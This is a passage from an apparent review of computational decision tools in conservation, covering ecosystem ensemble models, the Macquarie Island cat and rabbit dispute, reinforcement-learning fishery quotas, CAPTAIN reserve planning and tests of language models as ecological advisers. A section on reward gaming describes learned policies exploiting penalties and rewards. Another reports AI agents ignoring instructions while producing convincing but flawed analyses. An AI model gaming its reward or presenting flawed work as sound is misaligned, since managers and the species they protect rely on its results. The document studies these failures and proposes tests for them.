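Baker and colleagues applied the method to the return of wolves to Yellowstone and of dingoes to a national park in Australia. The ensemble reproduced the changes observed in Yellowstone and gave a wider range of possible outcomes for the dingoes. Yellowstone is the better evidence because it involved a real reintroduction, but the modellers already knew what had happened there. A wide range of forecasts is also more likely to include the true outcome, so including it is only a modest achievement. The method may be more useful for deciding what to monitor, because changes in small vertebrates or invertebrates were a good early sign in these models of how the rest of the ecosystem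 would change.

The requirement that every species can coexist indefinitely is hard to check, since nobody can observe an ecosystem's long-run balance. It is also an odd assumption to make about places that need managing because something has upset them. Vollert, Drovandi and Adams (2024), in *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling*, tested how much it matters. They modelled an Australian ecosystem with eight species or groups, removed half the dingoes in a single step, and looked at small vertebrates 35 days later. They did this with four different rules for which models to keep:

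| Rule for keeping a model | Models that predict fewer small vertebrates |
|---|---|
| All species can coexist indefinitely and recover from small disturbances | 92% |
| The same, with long-run numbers inside limits set by experts | 55% |
| Numbers stay inside the experts' limits for a set period | 64% |
| The same, and numbers never change implausibly fast | 66% |

With the usual rule, a manager would be confident that removing dingoes harms small vertebrates. With any of the others, the forecast is only a little better than chance. About half of the models that passed the third or fourth rule would have failed the first, even though they behaved reasonably throughout the period. The study didn't compare the four forecasts with a real removal, so it can't show which rule is best, but it does show that 92% agreement can come almost entirely from an assumption. Experts' limits are imperfect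 too, but a ranger can say whether the park has ever had more than 600 dingoes.

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Even after a real intervention, it can be hard to tell what effect it had. The best-known example is Macquarie Island, between Tasmania and Antarctica. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, people brought cats there in about 1820 and rabbits in 1878. The rabbits stripped the vegetation, and in 1978 managers began releasing the myxoma virus, which causes the rabbit disease myxomatosis. Rabbit numbers fell from about 130,000 to about 20,000, and the plants recovered. Meanwhile, cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, so managers set out to eradicate them and killed the last one in 2000. The rabbits then multiplied quickly and severely damaged the vegetation again.

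Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, blamed the damage rabbits did to Macquarie Island on the removal of the cats that had been eating them. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, disagreed. They noted that supplies of the virus used to control the rabbits had become irregular in 1999, and that the last batch, made in 2000, expired in April 2002. The rabbits also had twenty years of regrown plants to eat, and several autumns had been warm. Rabbits had first established themselves when the island was already full of cats, and were very numerous in the 1970s, when the cats were still there. Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats could have kept up with the rabbits' breeding, since by their estimate 2,000 females could produce nearly 40,000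 young a year.

In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom and colleagues answer that cats once had far more seabirds to eat, and turned to rabbits as the birds disappeared. They also fitted new models that included the number of rabbits staff shot with virus-soaked pellets each year. In these models, the loss of the cats accounted for about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits, depending on the set of rabbit counts used. The virus had a statistically significant effect with only one set, and Bergstrom and colleagues call that effect small.

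The effect of using less virus may not be small. The model gives the virus effect per rabbit shot, and the cat effect for all the cats together. Dividing the cat effect by the virus effect (0.165 by 0.00034) shows that about 485 fewer virus shots a year would raise rabbit numbers as much as removing every cat. The researchers' chart of annual shots goes up to 1,600, so a fall of that size is quite possible. They assumed that the virus had minimal effect from 2003 to 2006, when the remaining stock was past its expiry date. The cat variable only separates the years before the eradication from the years after it, so the estimated cat effect could include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time and wasn't in the model, such as the regrown vegetation.

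The cats and the virus disappeared over such similar periods that no statistical method is likely to separate their effects well. Cats probably kept rabbit numbers down somewhat, but nobody has established how much of the increase their removal caused. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, gives more weight to the virus and the food supply, though Springer had co-written the original objection. A later albatross study, *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, lists all four causes together.

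In their plan for the cats, the managers noted that rabbits might increase and budgeted for more virus, but they didn't foresee that production of the virus would stop. Even an ecosystem model with perfectly accurate interaction strengths would not have predicted this unless it included the supplier.

Managers then removed the rabbits, rats and mice together in a project with A$24.7 million of funding. Bad weather stopped the first attempt in 2010 after they had spread poison bait over about 8% of the island, and searchers found 960 bird carcasses. Before trying again, the team released a different rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits and so left far fewer poisoned ones for seabirds to scavenge. In 2011 the team baited the whole island twice, and searchers found 1,464 bird carcasses, far fewer per hectare baited than in 2010. The project succeeded, and the Tasmanian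 Government (2024) reports that vegetation has recovered and burrowing petrels are breeding there again. But the Australian Antarctic Division says gentoo penguins are declining and nobody really knows why.

Forecasts for these projects covered the numbers of rabbits, birds and plants, but not how the animals would die. Myxomatosis can leave a rabbit blind but still active, and repeated releases of the virus over decades may have caused more suffering than a single eradication.

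### Machine-learning forecasters and digital twins

A machine-learning forecaster can learn more complicated patterns from the records than the Lotka–Volterra equations allow, which might help if wrong equations were part of the trouble in the microcosms. But it can't recover information that the records don't contain. Managers who remove the ten foxes from the island deliberately cause a distribution shift. A neural network trained on decades of counts from the island with foxes has no better evidence about the island without them than the two simple models had.

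Records of past interventions help, but a program trained on them can misjudge what an intervention does. Managers tend to cull predators where birds are already doing badly. The culled sites may therefore have fewer birds in the records than the others, and a program trained to predict bird numbers could wrongly predict that culling harms birds. It might still forecast next year's counts very accurately, because culling would be a good sign that a site was doing badly.

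The digital twins hoped for in the 2024 horizon scan would face the same difficulty. Constant updates would keep a twin accurate about current conditions and let managers notice sooner if a forecast was going wrong. But managers still wouldn't learn the effect of removing the last cat until they had removed it.

Microbes are more promising for testing such forecasts. *Learning ecosystem-scale dynamics from microbiome data with MDSINE2* describes software that learns a model from repeated samples of a microbiome, a community of microbes such as the one in the gut. Researchers can use such a model to simulate changes that nobody has yet tried in an experiment, such as removing a species. The microcosm models could also make such forecasts, and they mostly disagreed, so the forecasts need testing against real removals.

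For a fair test, researchers would record the forecast, then remove the species from some randomly chosen communities and leave the others alone. They would compare both the forecast and simple guesses, such as "the prey will increase", with the real difference between the two groups. A laboratory could repeat this dozens of times with microbes, but a test with cats would take many islands and probably several decades.

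## Choosing actions by optimisation and reinforcement learning

After forecasting the results of each option, managers have to choose one, and most have to choose again the next year using new counts. A program can help by searching for a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation managers might observe. Fishing quotas are the best-studied example. Economists worked out the ideal rule for some simple fish populations decades ago, so researchers can check a program's policy against it.

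### A quota as a decision problem

Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, set out the problem in its standard mathematical form, a Markov decision process. For a fishery, its main parts are:

- the state s, which is the weight of fish in the sea (the stock)
- the action a, which is this year's quota
- the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each stock size next year, given this year's stock and quota
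- the reward r(s, a), for example the tonnes caught
- the discount factor γ, a number up to 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each year of delay.

A policy π gives a quota for every stock size. The best policy has the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

The discount factor, γ, can decide whether a species survives. With γ = 0.95 per year, a tonne of fish caught in 20 years counts as 0.36 tonnes today. If a slow-growing stock never increases by more than 4% a year, a tonne left in the sea becomes at most 1.04 tonnes next year, which counts as 0.99 tonnes now. When the reward is simply the catch, the best policy for such a stock is to catch every fish immediately.

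For small problems, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the final year. It soon becomes impractical as problems grow, because even three species with 1,000 possible stock sizes each make a billion combinations.

Nobody can see the whole stock. The hidden-state version of the problem adds an observation o, such as a survey result, and the probability E(o | s) of getting that result when the true state is s. The policy must now choose a quota from o. This is much harder, because different populations can produce the same survey result. A lake with many small fish may hold the same weight of fish as one with a few large ones, but the two will probably differ a good deal next year. Earlier surveys may help tell the two lakes apart, so the best quota can depend on those surveys as well as on o.

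### Two fixed rules

Suppose that a stock with X tonnes left after fishing grows by 0.4X(1 − X/1000) tonnes before the next season. Growth is fastest at X = 500, when it is 100 tonnes a year. A constant-escapement rule leaves 500 tonnes every year and allows boats to catch the rest. A constant-mortality rule takes the same share every year, in this case a sixth. In a steady environment both rules settle at 600 tonnes before fishing and a catch of 100, but they respond differently to good and bad years:

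| Stock at the start of the season (tonnes) | Catch under constant escapement | Catch under constant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 0 | 80 |
| 600 | 100 | 100 |
| 720 | 220 | 120 |

For a single species with random good and bad years, the best possible harvest rule is often constant escapement, which aims to leave the same number of fish uncaught each year. But this rule closes the fishery whenever the stock is low, and most US fisheries use something closer to constant mortality, which catches the same fraction of the stock each year.

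### Learned policies against fixed rules

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy by trial and error. The learning program, or agent, starts by setting roughly random quotas in a simulated fishery. Over many thousands of simulated years, it adjusts the policy so that quotas followed by a high total reward become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Researchers usually use catch records to build the simulator rather than to train the network directly. Many of these methods are called "model-free", meaning the agent never forecasts the stock. The name is a little misleading, because the simulator the agent learns from is itself a model.

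Lapeyrolerie and colleagues first tested their method on a one-species fishery with a known best policy. Across 100 simulated runs, the learned policy earned as much as the best one and kept slightly more fish in the sea. They also applied the learned policy to stock estimates for Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. It set quotas below the actual catches in every year and would eventually have closed the fishery, though nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

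Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, studied harder cases. They simulated four fisheries in runs of up to 200 years, ending a run early if any species almost died out. The reward was the total catch, minus a penalty if a run ended early. They tuned both fixed rules as well as they could for each fishery, then compared them with a learned policy over 100 runs.

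| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. One species | Learned policy matches constant escapement; constant mortality does much worse |
| 2. Three species, one of them fished | All three about equal |
| 3. Three species, two of them fished | Learned policy best, then constant mortality, then constant escapement |
| 4. As 3, but one fished species' growth rate halves over 100 years | Learned policy still ahead of both fixed rules, and constant mortality still ahead of constant escapement |

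The rule that was best for one species came last in the two most complicated fisheries. Most crashes there involved an unfished predator that ate both fished species. The learned policy resembled constant escapement, except that the amount of fish it left depended on the other species, and it reduced fishing when the predator became scarce. Constant mortality could also avoid most crashes if the researchers lowered the catch rate enough, but this reduced the reward considerably.

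The comparison favoured the network, which received exact predator numbers that the fixed rules didn't use. The study didn't test a handwritten rule such as "fish less when the predator is scarce", which might have closed much of the gap. It also assumed perfect counts and boats that caught exactly their quota.

Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, dropped the assumption of perfect counts. They simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta, with 20 age classes and a typical survey error of 10%. About one year in 40 produced 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. One network received only the surveyed weight of the stock, and another also received the average weight of a fish. The fixed rules included a Canadian precautionary rule, which reduces fishing when the stock is low, in a standard and a tuned version.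 The table gives average scores over 500 runs of 1,000 years for three different goals, where a higher score is better:

| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Tuned precautionary rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, stock weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, stock and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

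For the first two goals, a well-tuned simple rule did as well as either network. Learning clearly helped only with trophy fish, where the reward counted only fish more than ten years old. The second network spared a large generation until it had grown, then fished it hard, and scored about 30% more than the best fixed rule. But training doesn't always find the best policy a network can represent. On trophy fish, the first network did worse than the constant share, which it could have copied. The second network also did slightly worse than the first on steady catch, despite having more information.

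Policies with nearly the same total catch had very different fishing patterns, some steady and others in bursts. Managers could therefore choose between them on other grounds without losing much catch. All three goals measure fish by weight, but a tonne of small fish contains many more animals than a tonne of large ones. Someone concerned with the welfare of individual fish might choose the policy that kills the fewest.

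Model-free learning can also be wasteful when a good model is available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares several methods on a simulated fishery by their regret, the total shortfall against a policy calculated with full knowledge of the fishery. Two methods that estimated how the stock behaves and then calculated a quota had a regret of about 13 and 15. Q-learning, a simple model-free method, had about 275, which was still better than a cautious constant rule (447) or managing for the current year alone (753). The researchers had also helped Q-learning by using the true growth figures to limit the quotas it could try.

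### The forecast trap

Estimating a model first can work very well, but the model with the best forecasts doesn't always lead to the best decisions. *The Forecast Trap*, by the ecologist Carl Boettiger, shows this in a simulated fishery where striped bass and cormorants both eat herring, which the manager can't count. The manager wants to catch bass and herring without losing the cormorants. Model A forecast the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately, but the fishing levels chosen with it achieved only 38% of the possible benefit. Model B forecast too many bass and too few cormorants, yet the fishing levels chosen with it achieved almost all of the possible benefit.

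Boettiger's second example, with one species, shows why. The best quota depends mainly on the stock size at which the fish grow fastest. A model can be wrong about almost everything else and still get that right. The same thing can happen with the stock from the fixed-rule example. The table gives its true growth and the forecasts of two invented models:

| Fish left after fishing (tonnes) | True growth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
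|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 84 | 168 | 92 |
| 400 | 96 | 192 | 91 |
| 500 | 100 | 200 | 90 |
| 600 | 96 | 192 | 86 |

Model 1 forecasts twice the true growth, but its forecast is highest at the right stock size, so a manager who trusts it leaves 500 tonnes of fish in the sea and catches 100 tonnes a year. Model 2 is never wrong by more than 10 tonnes, but its forecast is highest at a stock of 300 tonnes. A manager who trusts it leaves 200 fewer tonnes in the sea and catches only 84 tonnes a year. Because this is close to the 92 tonnes the manager expected, they would probably take it as confirmation that the model works.

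Learning from experience led to worse decisions in Boettiger's simulations. The manager began 99% confident in the model that gave good decisions, then updated that confidence each year according to how well each model had forecast the stock. After one update, the manager was almost certain of the other model. Boettiger puts the loss from this learning at 58% of what the good model alone would have earned, or 32% with 42 candidate models. The duck-hunting procedure also gives more weight to models that forecast well, so in principle it could also come to favour a model that leads to worse decisions.

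These examples can't show how common the trap is. In the one-species example, the trap would disappear if the true model were among the candidates and the manager had enough data, but managers of real ecosystems never have the true model. Boettiger suggests considering a wider range of models and sometimes trying an action that none of them recommends. In the table's example, if the manager let the stock rise from 300 to 500 tonnes, Model 2 would predict slightly slower growth, but actual growth would increase by 16 tonnes.

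A model's flaws are not enough reason for managers to trust their instincts instead. Pacific Standard's *Sometimes, Even Bad Models Make Better Decisions Than People* describes a study by Matthew Holden, who had begun to doubt that the models he built for managers were useful. The study found that people typically made worse environmental decisions than models did, even when the models were wrong.

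### CAPTAIN and the choice of places to protect

CAPTAIN applies the same approach to a map. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) explains how it chooses land to restore. The simulator divides a region into cells and tracks how many individuals of each species live in each cell. These individuals multiply, spread to other cells and die from human disturbance. At each step, a small neural network scores every cell on 16 features, such as its cost, its disturbance and its number of endangered species. The program restores the 100 highest-scoring cells, the simulator moves forward one step, and the process repeats until 3,000 cells have been restored.

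The original version trains this network with evolution strategies. This method makes several copies of the network with small random changes, runs a whole simulation with each and shifts the network towards the copies with higher rewards. The reward is a weighted sum of carbon stored, benefit to species and money saved. In the simulations, even a fairly low weight on species greatly improved the results for threatened species and reduced the carbon stored only slightly. The team also ran CAPTAIN on data for trees in South America's Atlantic Forest, but only as a demonstration.

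In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) tested a new version on marine data from New Zealand, where the task was to choose 17,000 cells of sea to protect for 583 species. Evolution strategies score a whole simulation at once, so they don't show which choices helped. The new version uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates how much each step contributed. A further version estimates the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average.

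That range makes it possible to train for a risk-averse objective. One common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst quarter. Suppose one plan saves 100 species in three of four equally likely futures and 20 in the fourth, while another saves 75 in all of them. The first plan has the higher average, 80 against 75, but its CVaR for the worst quarter is 20, against 75 for the second. Quintero Ossa and colleagues aimed to improve CVaR by training one version only on the worst quarter of its simulated runs.

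The table shows how many species ended in each extinction-risk category, according to the simulator:

| Method (cells chosen per step) | Least Concern | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 | – |
| Evolution strategies (1,000) | 532 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 | not given |
| Evolution strategies (50) | 545 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 58 hours |
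| PPO (50) | 530 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 19 hours |
| PPO with range of outcomes (50) | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 43 hours |
| The same, trained on the worst quarter (50) | 548 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 55 hours |

Every method did far better than no protection, which left 102 species in the three threatened categories. Most of the difference between the methods came from how many cells they chose at each step. When evolution strategies chose 50 cells at a time instead of 1,000, the number of threatened species fell from 27 to 11. All three newer versions left 15 threatened species. Plain PPO's clear advantage was that it took a third of the training time.

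These small differences may be due to chance, because the team trained each version only once. Compared with its ordinary counterpart, the risk-averse version had more species in Least Concern and fewer in Near Threatened and Vulnerable, but two were still Endangered. The paper nonetheless concludes that the risk-averse version was no better on any measure. That version was also trained on twice as many simulated runs per update, so even a real difference might not come from risk aversion. Similar totals can come from very different maps, which would matter a great deal to a fishing community. The ordinary version that estimates the range of outcomes made choices that differed by 48% both from those of plain PPO and from those of evolution strategies with the same step size.

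### What ten identical results are worth

Quintero Ossa and colleagues tested each trained policy with ten random patterns of disturbance, and each policy produced identical species counts in all ten. They attribute this to the test conditions rather than to the reliability of the plans. The disturbance was too mild to move any species into a different category, and the climate followed the same scenario every time. The worst quarter of outcomes was therefore much the same as the average, so the risk-averse objective had no extra risk to reduce.

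Even if the ten tests had been independent samples of real futures, ten successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. They were closer to one test repeated ten times, and running 10,000 more would make the result look more certain without testing a second climate. The disturbance was also an artificial noise pattern, not the output of a climate model, and the simulated steps don't correspond to calendar years. The risk categories are the simulator's own estimates, so the table is not a forecast that 90 species will be out of danger by some date.

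A wider range of simulated futures would help. *BoreaRL* (2025) describes a simulator of northern forests that generates a new random climate for each training run, so that a policy can't adapt to just one future. But all the runs use the same equations for how trees, snow and carbon interact, so an error in those equations would affect every run.

### Reward gaming

A policy games its reward when it earns a high score without achieving what the designers wanted. *Pretty Darn Good Control* contains a small example. If a species crashed in year t, the run ended with a penalty of 100/t, which is 10 in year 10 but only 0.5 in year 200. In the one-species fishery, the learned policy sometimes fished hard when the stock was already very low. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think this was left over from early training, when a crash was coming anyway and the agent earned more by catching the last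 fish first. An agent that knew the date could have done more harm by catching nearly everything in the final year. Unfished stocks were usually between 0.5 and 1 in the same units as the penalty, so the reward for that catch could exceed the penalty.

CAPTAIN's reward for helping species has a similar weakness. Part of the reward depends on the share of a species' population that lives in restored cells. A plant species with 100 individuals in restored cells and 300 elsewhere scores 25%. If 200 of the 300 die, its score rises to 50%. A separate rule raises the species' extinction risk if it disappears from too many cells, but the rule counts cells, so it can miss a species that becomes sparse everywhere.

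Rewarding an agent for the total population of several species causes another problem, because the total doesn't show whether one of them is scarce. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulator of sea otters and the endangered abalone they eat. Its agents' reward was the sum of the two population densities, which is the same for 0.9 and 0.1 as for 0.5 and 0.5. After training, the researchers adjusted the policy to favour a balance between the species.

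One test is to plot the policy's action for every possible state, including rare ones, and ask someone who knows the animals to explain the odd parts. Another is to score the most successful runs on something outside the reward, such as the lowest number each species reached. This can also reveal choices that follow the reward correctly but managers might reject. In Lapeyrolerie and colleagues' simulation of an ecosystem near collapse, the learned policy prevented most collapses, but it stopped spending money on the 3 of 100 ecosystems that had declined furthest.

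### Simulator error

Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* that policies trained in a single simulator rarely work well in even slightly different conditions. Such policies may depend on details as trivial as the units of measurement or the length of a run, and real ecosystems will differ from a simulator much more than that. When Lubiana Botelho and colleagues fitted hundreds of models to the same laboratory ecosystem, the models usually gave different predictions of an intervention's effects. An agent trained in one of them might therefore learn a policy that fails in the others.

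The test is to train the policy in one simulator and then run it, unchanged, in several alternative simulators, some of which should have different equations and not just different parameter values. *Pretty Darn Good Control* varied its simulator's parameter values at random but trained a new policy for each set. The learned policies kept their advantage over constant escapement. This shows that the method works for a range of fisheries, but not that a policy trained for one fishery would still work if the simulator had misrepresented that fishery.

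Managers should test the fixed rule in the same rival simulators. Suppose a learned policy yields 110 tonnes a year in its own simulator and 40 in a rival, while the fixed rule yields 90 and 80. Managers seeking the highest average catch would choose the learned policy only if they were more than two-thirds sure that the first simulator was right. They can also train a second program to search for the conditions in which the learned policy does worst, then ask an ecologist whether those conditions could occur.

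### Exploration that managers can't undo

An agent learns by trying actions that may turn out badly. If a stock crashes in a simulator, the next run starts with a full one, but a crash in the wild may be permanent. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues' near-collapse simulation shows how this can happen. Environmental pressure starts at 0.19, and the ecosystem collapses when the pressure passes about 0.215. Reducing it to 0.21 isn't enough to reverse the collapse, because the ecosystem recovers only once the pressure falls to 0.165.

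Off-policy evaluation can sometimes replace an experiment by using past records to estimate how a new policy would have done. It gives more weight to the years when managers did what the new policy recommends. If they closed a fishery in one of every ten poor years and the new policy always would, each of those closures counts ten times. The estimate may then depend on only two or three years, and if managers never took the recommended action, the records contain no years from which to estimate its effect.

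If a field trial is necessary, managers can first simulate it in every rival model, stopping the action halfway through to see whether the population recovers. They should reject the trial if the population fails to recover in even one plausible model. They should also prefer cautious experiments. A manager caught in the forecast trap can learn a lot by lowering the quota for a few years, which costs some income, whereas raising it could destroy the stock.

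### Patrols and the poachers nobody sees

Planning ranger patrols combines several of these problems. A planning program tries to send rangers where they will deter the most poaching, but rangers see poaching only indirectly, through traps and camps, and only where they patrol (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023, *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*). Poachers also respond to the patrols, which makes planning them harder than placing cameras for animals that ignore the cameras.

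Suppose poachers set 40 snares in an eastern valley and 10 in a western one. The program sends all the rangers east, and the poachers move until there are 10 snares in the east and 40 in the west. The rangers' records show a 75% fall in snares, even though there are still 50 in the reserve. A program trained on these records would rate its patrols as successful. If its reward were instead the number of snares found, patrols that deterred poachers would receive a lower reward than patrols that let them continue.

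As with camera surveys, managers can test for this by sending a fixed share of patrols to random places and judging the program only by what those patrols find. They also need to record how long each patrol searched. To measure how many snares rangers miss, staff can hide a known number of harmless dummy snares. If a patrol finds 6 of 20, its count of real snares is probably less than a third of the true number, since poachers have more reason to hide theirs well.

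## Using language models as ecological advisers

CAPTAIN and the fishery programs need a simulator and a written reward, and few managers have either. A manager who wonders whether a fence would help the newts in a pond can instead ask a large language model. This is a program that learns to predict the next words in large amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents and write code.

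Ecologists are trying these models on other jobs too. *Mining for Species, Locations, Habitats, and Ecosystems from Scientific Papers* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract such details from research on invasive species. *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* (2026) tried another OpenAI model, Codex, on unorganised biodiversity data, with a person reviewing the output. Members of South Africa's 2026 horizon scan describe two more uses in the online magazine Stuff: drafting environmental impact assessments, and reading hundreds of papers to help decide which species are at risk of extinction.

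Mistakes are much easier to catch in some of these tasks than in others. If a model extracts a location from a paper, anyone can check it against the text in a minute. An omission from an impact assessment is harder to notice when no document mentions the missing fact, such as a neighbour's plan to extend a farm. The scan's members call chatbots a tempting shortcut for impact assessments, but point out that an ecologist who visits the site may learn of such plans by talking to people.

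### Memory and retrieval

A chatbot without a search tool answers from patterns it learned in training, and it may cite studies that don't exist. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program first searches a collection, such as a database of field trials, for the most relevant documents and adds them to the question. The model then writes its answer from that text, and the reader can check it against the same documents. If the search picks the wrong documents, the model may still give an answer that looks just as well supported.

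*Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval* (Iyer, Christie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much retrieval helps, using Conservation Evidence, a database that summarises more than 8,800 studies of whether conservation actions work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from these summaries, and automatic filtering reduced the questions to 1,867. Two researchers from the database's team then selected 45 clear questions, and six of their colleagues answered these using the database.

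The six experts averaged 94.8%. With the best search method, the ten models scored between 86.7% and 97.8%, and only the weakest was significantly worse than a randomly chosen expert. The top two models beat the average expert by little more than one question out of 45, which is too small a lead to conclude that they did better. The models answered almost at once, while the experts took a median of about two minutes and twenty seconds per question.

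The full set of 1,867 questions is better for comparing search methods. Sparse retrieval looks for matching keywords, so it can miss a summary about amphibians if the question mentions only toads. Dense retrieval turns each text into a string of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and returns the closest matches. Hybrid retrieval takes the top five results from each method, and a small model then compares them with the question and keeps the best two. The table gives scores for the strongest and weakest of the ten models:

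| What the model received | Right summary included | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | – | 69.8% | 62.6% |
| Two summaries from sparse retrieval | 61.8% | 83.2% | 73.9% |
| Two summaries from dense retrieval | 75.2% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Two summaries from hybrid retrieval | 83.2% | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| The right summary and an irrelevant one | 100% | 94.4% | 86.1% |
| The right summary alone | 100% | 95.3% | 90.4% |

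For this task, a small model with good search outperforms a large model without it. Hybrid retrieval raised GPT-4o's score by about 20 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between GPT-4o and the weakest model when neither used retrieval.

These figures also give a rough estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy when the search fails. Hybrid retrieval found the right summary for 83.2% of questions. If GPT-4o answered 94.4% of those correctly, as it did when given the right summary and an irrelevant one, they account for 78.5 of its 90.2 points. The other 11.7 points must come from the 16.8% of questions for which the search missed the right summary, so its accuracy on them would be about 69%, almost the same as its score from memory. A manager would see two documents attached to those answers as well, although neither was the one the question came from.

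Managers' questions are likely to be harder than the exam's. Every exam question had an answer in the database, because Iyer and colleagues left out the actions that no study had tested, about 1,640 of the database's 3,890. If a manager asks about one of these, the right answer is that nobody has tested it. A multiple-choice exam can't show whether a model would give that answer or make up a trial. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher, particularly if they can search again when the first results look poor.

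### Species facts and extinction risk

Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, tested memory alone on a much larger scale. With web search switched off, Uryu asked five models about 21,955 species on the Red List, the standard international list of species' extinction risk. The models averaged 94.9% on multiple-choice questions about classification, such as which family a species belongs to, but gave the right extinction-risk category only 27.2% of the time. Uryu writes that this was better than the simple baselines, but always choosing the most common category would have scored 32.2%. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 42.8%.

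The models did best on the animals that people write most about. They gave the right conservation category for 51% of mammals, 36% of birds, 34% of fishes, 34% of amphibians and 19% of plants. When listing the countries where a species lives, they scored 54% for vertebrates and 17% for fungi. Most wrong categories were close to the right one, such as Vulnerable instead of Endangered, but such an error could still exclude a species from funding that depends on its category.

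Uryu concludes that language models are good at retrieving facts and poor at the reasoning behind an assessment. The test can't establish that they reason poorly, because the models received none of the evidence that Red List assessors use, such as population declines and range sizes. A model may have given a wrong category only because it hadn't memorised the published one. To test reasoning, researchers could give a model the evidence for newly assessed species and withhold the category. That would also be closer to real triage, because a species with no assessment has no category to memorise.

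Uryu's figures for threats, such as hunting or logging, are hard to use because they contradict each other. The models reportedly named at least one correct threat for 90% of species and an average of 1.7 wrong ones for each. If so, at least a third of the named threats were correct, yet the reported precision is 4.2%. According to Uryu, *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?* (Dorm, Millard and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test, also found weaknesses in classifying threats and drawing range maps. The two models in that test did beat naive baselines.

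Performance also varied by topic in Iyer and colleagues' exam, where the models did worst on reptiles, invasive freshwater species, and butterflies and moths. There is less evidence on whether performance varies by region. Members of the South African scan argue that chatbots favour research from well-known institutions in the global North and might, for example, recommend planting trees on African savannah. The worry is plausible, since trees can harm a grassland's native species, but the example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often chatbots make such mistakes. Researchers could test this directly by asking chatbots the same management question about matched sites in different regions and having local ecologists grade the answers.

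### Agents that run analyses

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running code or other tools and using each result to choose the next step. *CamAgent* (2026) describes one that analyses camera-trap records in response to plain-language requests. *An AI-Supported Platform for Marine Ecosystem Modelling* (Spillias, 2026) presents software for building models that only a small number of specialists can currently run. The hope is that people who know a stretch of coast well could use such models themselves.

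An AI agent's ecological analysis may not be reliable. Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* (2026), a blog post by researchers who tested four language models, describes how the models did on three tasks: relating fish numbers to coral habitat, fitting a growth curve, and calculating the catch that a fishery gets from each young fish that enters it. Each model did each task ten times, following several pages of instructions.

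The two Claude models repeatedly applied natural deaths to the youngest age class in the catch calculation, despite instructions not to. If natural mortality were 0.2 a year, one extra year of it would make every later age class, and the estimated catch, about 18% too small. In the coral task, the researchers deliberately left out of the instructions the standard step of checking whether the explanatory variables rise and fall together, and none of the agents did it. Their reports looked coherent, but the variables overlapped so strongly that the analysis couldn't reliably separate their effects, as with the loss of the cats and the virus on Macquarie Island.

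Accuracy also varied considerably between runs, and Seascapemodels suggests running several agents and comparing their results. This should catch occasional slips, but not an omission that every run shares. The post concludes more broadly that agents save time for people who could have done the analysis themselves. This raises a concern about Spillias's platform, since most of its intended users aren't modellers. They may notice an absurd number of fish, but probably not a death rate applied one year too early. Even a correctly built ecosystem model may predict the effects of an intervention badly.

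Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, tested nine models on 103 environmental tasks using maps and statistics for Spain and Portugal. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, passed every check on 61.7% of the tasks. The top four models passed 86–90% of the individual checks, which is consistent with that lower figure. If a task has five independent checks and a model has a 90% chance of passing each, it will pass all five only 59% of the time. Some failures were due to wording, because the scoring looks for required keywords. Others were more basic. In most runs of a task comparing how suitable two provinces were for storing carbon dioxide, the model never called the tool that makes the comparison. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of those tested, so 61.7% is out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

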